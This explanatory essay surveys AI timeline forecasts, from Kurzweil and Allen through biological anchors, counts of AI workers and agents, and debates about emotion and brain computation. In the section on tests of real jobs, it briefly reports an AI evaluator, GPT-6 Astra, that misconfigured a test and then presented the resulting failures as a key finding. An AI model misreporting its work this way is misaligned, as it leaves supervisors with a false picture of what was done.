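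AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* presents the argument as a process of elimination. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought our understanding of the brain was advancing too slowly. He ruled out duplication because even a perfect scan would not show how the parts behave, and he thought AI research was neither close to building an equivalent nor improving exponentially. He concluded that none of the three would succeed by 2045. AI Impacts found too little evidence in Allen's article to judge this. Progress may be slow and much work may remain, but nobody can say whether a given date is out of reach without measuring both.

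In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that his critics had ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. Allen had written that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, in which one particle's path is unpredictable but the gas as a whole is predictable. (The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints parts of both essays.) The comparison is weak because a gas contains an enormous number of particles that obey unchanging laws, whereas progress in computing depends on a limited number of companies that all react to the same markets. The amount of computation $1,000 buys has also fallen far behind the curve he projected.

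His reply about complexity was stronger. By his count, the brain's design takes up only tens of millions of bytes in the genome. That is too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately, so most of the wiring must consist of repeated patterns, including about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms in the cortex. Experience adds a great deal of information, but AI systems can learn from experience too.

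A short design can still be very hard to discover or understand. The genome also needs a growing body to produce a brain, and Kurzweil's count leaves out that body's chemistry. But his argument shows that designers might need to supply only a small part of an intelligent system and could leave the rest to learning.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that engineers do not have to understand intelligence before they can build it. He thought scanning would let them simulate systems they did not understand. Allen's point about scans applies here too, since a simulation needs rules for how the parts behave. But engineers can instead train a system they do not understand.

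### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a machine could run as fast as a brain. In her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, kept the estimate of the brain's computing capacity but used it to ask how much computation it would take to train a machine to do what people do, and when someone would be able to afford it.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A network starts in a random state, attempts a task many times, and adjusts its internal wiring after each attempt. No one has to know the right wiring in advance, so developers can in effect use computation to produce software. Karnofsky forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and was mainly interested in systems that could automate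 everything people do to advance science and technology.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the brain's "training" has no single obvious meaning, so Cotra used six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors:

- **Lifetime anchor.** Training takes as much computation as a human brain does from birth to the age of 32.
- **Three neural network anchors.** Training takes as much computation as current methods would need for a network about as powerful as a brain. The three versions assume short, medium and long tasks.
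- **Genome anchor.** The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- **Evolution anchor.** Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, and Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s:

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

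This is an amount of computation rather than a speed. OpenAI had used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, its language model of 2020, so on this anchor the largest AI systems were already within a factor of ten of a human upbringing. But AI systems needed far more examples than a child does. Cotra gave more weight to the neural network anchors, which take this into account:

**training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per attempt × number of attempts**

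Cotra assumed that the network would have to be about ten times as powerful as a brain, in case machines are less efficient, and so would use 10^16 FLOP per second of thought. If the network needs 10^14 attempts to learn a task, one-second tasks take 10^30 FLOP to learn and day-long tasks take about 10^35. Her median estimates with 2020 methods were 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium-length tasks, 10^38 for long ones, and 10^41 for the evolution anchor.

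The length of each attempt therefore matters far more than the uncertainty about the brain. Karnofsky reports that reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, because a long task may be a series of short ones. For example, a system that can write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays.

In 2021 Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized system on the hardest tasks at around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra projected that hardware would get cheaper, training methods would improve, and AI companies' budgets would grow to $1 trillion or more. In this projection, transformative AI becomes likely when companies can afford the training. The date still depends on when one quantity reaches another, but the quantities are budget and training cost rather than machine and human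 computation.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says she originally estimated a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians from 2040 on her aggressive assumptions to 2090 on her conservative ones. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at 15 per cent. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, she now thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

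Cotra's method reduces the software problem but does not remove it. Karnofsky acknowledged that the method treats computing power as the bottleneck, and so assumes that transformative AI will probably follow once someone can pay for the training. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way for the system to attempt the real task a huge number of times. Repeated attempts are easy to arrange when the task is predicting the next word of a text, but much harder when it is running a laboratory.

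### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is very little help in estimating how much the other needs. Training a network differs from growing up or evolving. He also argued that people who understand intelligence better will need less computation to produce it. McCarthy had made much the same point about chess. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find entirely new approaches that forecasts of gradual improvement would miss.

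A weakness in Cotra's estimate that supports him was pointed out only in 2026. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient machines were than brains by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that AI was roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noted that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the AI methods of 2020, so they would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. But AI methods improve quickly. If they become three times as efficient every year, a 300-fold gap closes in just over five years.

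In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) replied to sceptics that the anchors were never supposed to give an exact date. He accepted that the framework overemphasised computing power but thought it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might come. This defence works better for the late limit than for the early one. It is reasonable to expect transformative AI by the time people can afford even very inefficient training. But more efficient methods can always bring the date forward, and the anchors don't limit how far.

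*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a retrospective, discusses when rough guesses can be combined into a good estimate. If five guesses are multiplied together and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of between four and five. Combining guesses fails if one of them has no connection with reality. The post's example is the evolution anchor, more than 90 per cent of which turned out to be computation by nematodes, a group of tiny worms. How much computing these worms did has no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent.

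### Why the 2050 date was too late

Scott Alexander defended part of Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in early 2026. Companies built giant data centres and AI improved as they used more computation, much as she had predicted, and she was close on spending and the price of computing. He blamed most of the error on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch AI's data showed it growing by about 200 per cent.

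Cotra relied mainly on work by Hernandez and Brown (2020) on image classifiers. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less training computation than the 2012 program AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not yet test their methods on it directly. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult ones, where more improvements are still available. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

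Growth in "effective" computation is the growth in computation multiplied by the growth in efficiency. By Alexander's account, forecasters had expected it to be 3.6-fold a year, but it was actually 10.7-fold. He described the total distance as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to cover at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the anchor moves the date by less than two years at either rate, so the growth rate mattered much more than the figure for the brain, as it did in Kurzweil's $1,000 forecast.

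Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it in 2025, the result was 2030. This is encouraging for the method, but it is not a successful prediction, because Crox corrected the forecast after seeing five years of data. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also suggested that, if social pressure had influenced the original date, Cotra might have responded to a better figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. No one can test this, but the model's many uncertain inputs make it possible.

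Critics also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new approach ever arrived. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points to test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while working on an answer. OpenAI used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, little more than twice GPT-4's total, although earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress therefore came from something Cotra's model did not measure. Alexander considered this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Test-time compute is still computation, so it supports Cotra's view that computing power was central, but it weakens the link she drew between the size of a training run and what the resulting system can do.

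Yudkowsky predicted a date before 2050 because he expected that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. Alexander judged this reasoning correct and thought existing methods were succeeding first. Some forecasters since then still extrapolate computing power but no longer compare it with the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, built a model that uses the length of the tasks AI systems can already complete to estimate how much computation an automated programmer would require.

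### What the large models settled

Developers got the software by training very large neural networks, without needing working models of scanned brains. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major open theorems in mathematics. If each brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's AI chips at that time had less than 1 per cent of humanity's computing capacity. Machines therefore surpassed the best people in at least one demanding field well before their total computing capacity matched humanity's.

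Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not deliver the software on Kurzweil's schedule, but wrong that building it required a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Kurzweil was wrong to expect the software to come from neuroscience, though his claim that a small design plus a lot of learning could produce intelligence has held up well. Artificial neural networks also take their basic idea from neurons, although they copy very little of how a brain works.

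McCarthy was right that new ideas mattered. Researchers found better ways to train networks, which made the same amount of computation about three times as productive every year. But these were not the kind of ideas he expected. In 2007 he said programs played the board game Go badly because researchers did not understand how people divide a position into parts. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which nobody had programmed to divide positions this way, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using networks that had learned from millions of positions.

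The hardware of the 1970s was also far too weak for the methods that worked. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which would have taken a 1 MIPS computer more than 600 billion years. McCarthy's claim could still come true in principle. If the computation needed for the same result keeps falling threefold a year, then after about 23 more years such a computer could do the training in ten years, provided the model fit in its memory. But researchers discovered these methods by running experiments on much faster machines, so even then the slow computer would not have been enough to develop them.

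Moravec's view has held up best. Learning replaced hand-written programs as computers became more powerful, and companies train a model once on large machines and then copy it, as he expected robot makers to do. However, his idea that AI keeps pace with hardware leaves out gains in efficiency, which by Epoch AI's figures contributed almost as much to recent progress as growth in computation.

The anchors' record is mixed. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the lifetime anchor runs from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Training GPT-3 had already taken more than the bottom of this range, and training GPT-4.5, released in 2025, took more than the top. Alexander thought the anchors matched AI's progress well overall, but the neural network anchor for medium-length tasks looks much too high for mathematics. Cotra's median for that anchor was 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Threefold improvement each year for six years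 would reduce it to about 4 × 10^31, still more than twenty times the roughly 10^30 FLOP that all the AI chips in the world in late 2026 could do in a year at full speed. Proving a major theorem can take people years, so AI systems either learned long tasks from short ones or needed far fewer attempts than she assumed.

The crossing-date formula can take software into account if it includes two more quantities. Let h be the yearly growth of computing capacity, a the yearly growth of software efficiency, and s the amount of useful work that software gets from one operation at the starting date, compared with a brain:

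**t\* = t0 + log(H / (s × M0)) / log(h × a)**

At the end of 2025, the estimated capacity of all human brains was 415 times that of the world's AI chips. If hardware capacity grows 2.5-fold a year (h = 2.5) and software efficiency grows 3-fold (a = 3), effective capacity grows 7.5-fold a year. If software was exactly as efficient as the brain at the end of 2025, machines reach parity at the end of 2028, compared with mid-2032 from hardware growth alone. If it was a hundred times less efficient, they reach parity in 2031, and if it was a hundred times more efficient, by autumn 2026. These dates also assume that software improves as fast at all kinds of work as it does at training, which nobody has shown.

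No one has a figure for s, and it must differ greatly from one task to another. Computers need far fewer operations than a brain to multiply two numbers, but a child can learn a new word from fewer examples than most AI systems have needed. A forecaster who wants a single date must therefore choose which tasks to compare and how to weight them.

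## Counting AI workers instead of brain equivalents

Some forecasters now estimate how many workers the world's chips could replace, rather than how many brains the chips equal. They divide the amount AI systems produce, or the hours those systems can run, by the amount one person produces or the hours one person works. This method replaces the estimate of the brain's computing capacity with a comparison of people and AI systems, which is easier to check because a researcher can give both the same task and record what each needs to finish it.

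### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run for tasks that its model GPT-5 could already do. Epoch counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. An English word averages about 1.33 tokens.

The first step was to find how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first started from hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models rather than to train them. Allowing for the fact that chips running a model reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, these could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token:

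**10^25 FLOP a day ÷ (1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day**

The second estimate was based on ChatGPT usage. ChatGPT sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and projecting forward from that gave about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for programs that use the model directly, for a total of 20 trillion. Mixing the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

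Epoch AI found this comparable to the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported for its own models. But that total apparently included text the models read as well as text they wrote. Thompson (2026), an analyst who tracks AI output on his website LifeArchitect, assumes that about a quarter of such totals is output. On that assumption, Google's models wrote about 9 trillion tokens a day, so the comparison supports little more than the order of magnitude.

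The second step was to find how many tokens equal a day of human work. Counting only what people write or speak would leave out most of what they do, so Epoch AI used the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute:

**380 words a minute × 480 minutes × 1.33 tokens per word = about 240,000 tokens per working day**

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI tested that assumption using tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long people take to do the tasks it gives to AI systems. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

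Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. The 90 per cent interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies that GPT-5 needs about 2.7 million tokens to do a day of human work, or eleven for every token of human thought. This ratio varies by task, and Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

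### The brain count for the same chips

Epoch AI also did the older calculation of brain equivalents. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 8.6 × 10^19 operations in 24 hours, so 10^25 operations a day equal about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI described this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But its estimate of 7 million workers is only 70 times larger, and the article's notes do not explain the 500-fold figure. A 500-fold gap would require 50 million workers, which is closer to the 80 million estimated from thinking speed alone.

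Part of the gap comes from comparing brains that run all day with workers who stop after eight hours. Chips can run for three eight-hour shifts a day, so if each worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s for one shift, the same hardware equals about 350,000 workers.

| Method | Equivalent of one worker's day | Workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Brain running 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 100,000 |
| Brain running 8 hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | about 350,000 |
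| Software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | about 2.7 million tokens | 7 million |

That leaves a factor of 20 between the brain count and the combined median. One explanation is that GPT-5 gets about 20 times as much useful work from each operation as a brain does, on the tasks it can do. That would make s, the software term in the extended crossing-date formula, roughly 20, though Epoch AI's interval allows values from about 1 to nearly 900. The other is that the brain figure is too high. If a brain does 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, the gap disappears. We can't tell from token counts which explanation is right, but a forecaster who only wants to know how much work the chips can do no longer needs to know.

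Counting workers also gives an earlier crossing date. Seven million AI workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers for each. If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 had run GPT-5 equally well, they would have supplied about 290 million workers. The world has roughly 3.5 billion human workers, twelve times as many. At one doubling every nine months, AI workers would match that number in autumn 2028, nearly four years before the mid-2032 date for parity with all human brains. About eleven months of the difference comes from leaving out people who do not work.

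At the top end of Epoch AI's interval, machines had already passed the human workforce by the end of 2025, while at the bottom end they pass it in late 2031. All these dates assume that the extra workers would have tasks they could do.

### When machines write more than people

Thompson used tokens to compare AI with everybody on Earth. In February 2026 he projected that AI models would produce more text each day than all people speak and write by June of that year. He took 13,000 spoken words per person per day from a study of 2,197 people and added 3,000 for writing:

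**16,000 words × 1.33 tokens × 8.3 billion people = about 176 trillion tokens a day**

His projection implies that AI output had reached about 60 trillion tokens a day by the end of 2025. He assumed that it would grow tenfold a year, or triple in under six months.

The totals he later added to his page do not confirm that the crossing happened on time. Google reported about 107 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, and China's total had reached 140 trillion a day in March. If a quarter of each was output, together they produced about 62 trillion output tokens a day, just over a third of the human figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone else outside China would have had to produce the remaining 114 trillion.

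The human figure also leaves out thinking, while the machine figure includes the long working notes that many models write before they answer. Counting eight hours of thought a day at the speed Epoch AI uses would raise the human total to about 2,000 trillion tokens and delay the projected crossing by about a year.

A larger problem is that tokens measure length rather than work. Thompson reports that models that reason before answering use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question, so total output can rise sharply even when people ask the same number of questions. Token use also differs between models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on a collection of nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. It also got the highest score, so the extra tokens may have helped.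 But a count based on thinking speed would treat it as nearly four times as many workers as the median model, even though both took the same tests.

### Counting agents by the hour

Another way to count AI workers is by time. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those that write software for programmers. They asked how many such sessions the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run at once.

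The estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, because that supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Projected shipments of this memory imply a number of chips, expressed as Nvidia GB300s. Multiplying that number by how many agents one GB300 can run gives 33 to 171 million agents at once for the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which summarises the full report.

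An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. Together, the agents would match the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model from a Chinese company, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees, more than twice the number of people who now work. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Stewart describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound because it depends on cheap models.

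These estimates assume that companies use all of the hardware to run agents. But AI companies also need chips for training and experiments, and builders may not finish the data centres in time. When Li and Bye estimated the revenue from these chips, they assumed only 20 per cent of the computing would serve paying customers. If only a fifth of the hardware ran agents, agents using the best models would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees.

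There may also be too few customers. At October 2026 prices, customers would have to pay $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year for even that fifth. The leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. But prices will probably fall. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper agents would attract more customers, but each agent would bring in less.

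Like a token, an hour of an agent's time is not a fixed unit, because agents work at different speeds. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can run while keeping each above a chosen speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it uses 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Human thought, at 380 words a minute, is about 8 tokens a second. The slowest of these agents therefore produces text more than twice as fast as a person thinks, and the fastest more than twenty times as fast. Operators can usually run more agents on the same chips by running each one more slowly, so a count of agents means little without their speed.

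AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about superintelligent AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of its best system at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives 50 million workers' worth of thought. But the million fast copies could finish some jobs sooner than 50 million ordinary workers could, because adding workers doesn't speed up a job in which each step depends on the one before.

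### Tests on real jobs

A count that fixed the speed and the number of tokens would still assume that the agents' work was as good as a person's. Researchers have begun to test this assumption on jobs that people are paid to do.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and web applications. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each system's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

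This was a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months, far more than the growth in the number of chips. Better models account for only part of it, because the later tests also used better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its files. Even after this rise, clients would have had reason to reject almost three-fifths of the work. The index also leaves out much of what employees do, since it covers only projects that a freelancer can hand over as finished files.

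In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher proposed collecting tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly testing how well AI does them. He tried this on his own job, and the agents failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the trial to other staff's work. They gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

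The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. Its report presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have left a supervisor who relied on it worse off than one with no report.

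The next round included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard. A single organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its staff set the standard themselves. But the staff had a practical reason to notice when a model was good enough. They had already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

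The ORGWorld benchmark, which tested whole workdays, gave a more favourable result. It put 18 models through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 per cent, and 13 of the other models completed less than 20 per cent. This spread matters for any count of agents because the billions in the highest estimates would have to run on cheaper models than the top scorers.

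### Why more agents cannot fill the gap

Epoch AI restricted its count of 7 million to tasks that AI systems could already do, and warned that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. The restriction is easy to lose once the number is compared with a country's workforce. Suppose an occupation employs L people, AI can do a share f of its work well enough, and there is hardware for N digital workers. The number of people whose work AI can do is then

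**the smaller of N and f × L**

In an occupation with a million freelancers, Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3 per cent means that AI could do the work of 413,000 of them, if all projects take equally long. Hardware for 10 million digital workers would not raise that number, and more than 9.5 million of those digital workers would have no useful work in that occupation.

The saving is smaller still if nobody knows in advance which projects the AI will get right. Suppose 1,000 projects would each take a person ten hours, and checking the AI's version of each takes one hour. People spend 1,000 hours checking and 5,870 hours redoing the 587 projects that failed, which is 31 per cent less than the original 10,000 hours. At the 2.5 per cent success rate of 2025, the same process would have taken 10,750 hours, longer than doing the work without AI. Under these assumptions, AI saves no time until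 it succeeds on more than a tenth of projects, however many agents are available.

Employers can avoid some of this waste by giving AI only the parts of a job it does reliably. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that one in five workers now gave AI some tasks they used to give a colleague or contractor. Employers have a strong financial incentive to use AI this way. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. A cheap agent can therefore change an occupation even if it can't do anyone's whole job.

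The count can also be too low. Epoch AI expects it to become a lower bound on AI's economic effect as systems become more capable, because they will also do things that no person can. By late 2026, AI systems had already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and no number of average employees would have been a substitute for them. A figure for the whole workforce has to combine such work with tasks that the same systems still fail, and there is no rule for weighing the two using tokens and hours.

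## Whether the count leaves out emotion and experience

A machine could do as many operations per second as a brain and still lack much of what people value in one another. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, complained that advocates of the singularity ignore emotions, curiosity, intuition, values, experience, wisdom and humour, among other things. Critics who make this complaint often run together three claims:

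- The count is too low, because emotion and experience depend on brain processes that the estimate omits.
- The count measures the wrong thing, because no number of operations per second would supply what is missing.
- The count omits something that matters to people but has no bearing on when machines will change human affairs.

Even a large undercount would not move the date far. If machine computation doubles every nine months, multiplying Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computation by a thousand moves aggregate parity from 2032 to 2040.

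### Emotion and decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known case that good decisions depend on emotion. *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom of the frontal lobes, near the midline of the brain. These patients scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory, language and logic, but they planned badly, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and social standing. They also felt and showed less emotion than other people in situations that usually provoke it.

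Damasio proposed that this region links kinds of situations to the bodily states that accompanied them in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the link reactivates the state, which marks an option as good or bad. He called these signals somatic markers. They quickly rule out some options, leaving fewer to reason about. Without them, the options look much alike, and the person has to work through each one by logic, which is slow and ignores past experience.

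His group tested this with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, on a schedule the players don't know. Ten cards from a $100 deck bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250, whereas ten cards from a $50 deck bring in $500 and cost $250, for a net gain of $250.

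The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and settled on the $50 decks by about halfway through. The six patients kept drawing mostly from the $100 decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In another experiment, the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. Healthy players began to show a rise in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients showed no rise before drawing, although they reacted normally after losing money.

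Damasio's group reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) that healthy players favored the good decks before they could say which ones were good. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland suspected that the original questions had been too vague to bring out what players knew. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and after every ten cards that followed. Each time, most students could name a deck that had been among the best for them so far. The students reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so unconscious markers were not needed to explain their choices.

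Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the critics had neither tested patients nor measured skin conductance. This reply is fair but limited. Healthy players may know which decks are good, but that doesn't explain the patients, who, in Damasio's view, could picture the likely outcomes and still failed to act on them.

The patients' losses could also have other explanations. In one of the bad decks, the large penalties come late, so the deck looks good at first and players have to change their minds about it. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that patients with this damage are poor at such reversals, which could explain their results without reference to bodily signals.

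People with many other kinds of brain damage also do poorly on the task. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies covering 994 people with brain injuries, who on average scored a little over half a standard deviation below the controls. Some of the studies reviewed in the paper found equally poor scores wherever the damage was, and one found that patients with prefrontal damage did no worse than healthy people.

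The bodily part of the hypothesis has fared worst. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that the brain must already have evaluated a reward or a threat before the body can react to it, so sending the signal through the body adds little. Damasio himself thought the brain often bypassed the body through what he called the "as if body loop", in which the brain produces the pattern of activity that a bodily change would have caused, without the body changing. He suspected that people used this loop more often than the one through the body.

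People can reason well and still decide badly, and much of the reason seems to be that they lack a quick, learned sense of which options are worth considering. Programs can have something similar to this sense. AlphaGo used a network that estimated who was winning, which let it drop poor lines of play without following them to the end. That network did part of what Damasio attributed to emotion, using ordinary computer operations.

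Nor have the usual estimates left out the parts of the brain that handle emotion, since Moravec's and Carlsmith's both cover the whole brain.

### Brain chemistry

The stronger argument that the count is too low concerns neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through a region of the brain and change how strongly its neurons respond to one another. In crabs, about thirty neurons control the stomach's movements, and they produce quite different rhythms depending on which neuromodulators are present, although the wiring stays the same. We therefore can't tell what a circuit computes just from a map of its connections and a count of its spikes. Damasio thought emotions worked partly in this way, with dopamine biasing a person's reasoning without their noticing.

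Imitating such effects may not take much computation. If ten neuromodulators each strengthened or weakened the effect of every spike that arrives at a synapse, a simulation would need about ten extra multiplications per spike. Carlsmith's low case allows one operation per spike, so the synapses would take eleven times as much computation, which would delay aggregate parity by about two and a half years. His high case allows 100 operations per spike, so ten more would hardly change it.

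The delay would be much longer if a machine had to follow the chemistry inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a simulation that tracks metabolism would need 10^25 FLOP/s per brain, ten billion times Carlsmith's best guess. At nine months per doubling, that would move parity from 2032 to about 2057. But nobody has shown that a machine needs to copy the brain's chemistry to do what emotions do for human decisions.

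### Whether machines could love

A critic can accept all this and still say that a program that ranks options feels nothing. Lunceford (2018), in *Love, Emotion and the Singularity*, used romantic love to argue this point. Love involves the brain, hormones and the rest of the body, and early in a relationship each partner's hormone levels affect the other's. It probably evolved because it kept couples together while they raised helpless children. A machine has no children to raise and no need of company, so Lunceford asked why it would love anyone. He concluded that a singularity matching human emotion would have to be partly organic and would come about gradually in people who had merged with their technology.

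Lunceford was replying to Kurzweil, who had predicted that machines would also match human emotional intelligence. Kurzweil had described machines that pool their memories and then separate again, and said that humans call this falling in love, but Lunceford thought it sounded more like working for a corporation.

He accepted that machines may have little reason to have emotions, and directed his argument only at people who expect a singularity modelled on human beings. If he is right, Kurzweil was wrong about emotional parity, but machines without feelings could still transform science or the economy on the predicted date. His alternative is also close to what Kurzweil expected. The chapter reproduced by The Kurzweil Library describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human biology and technology.

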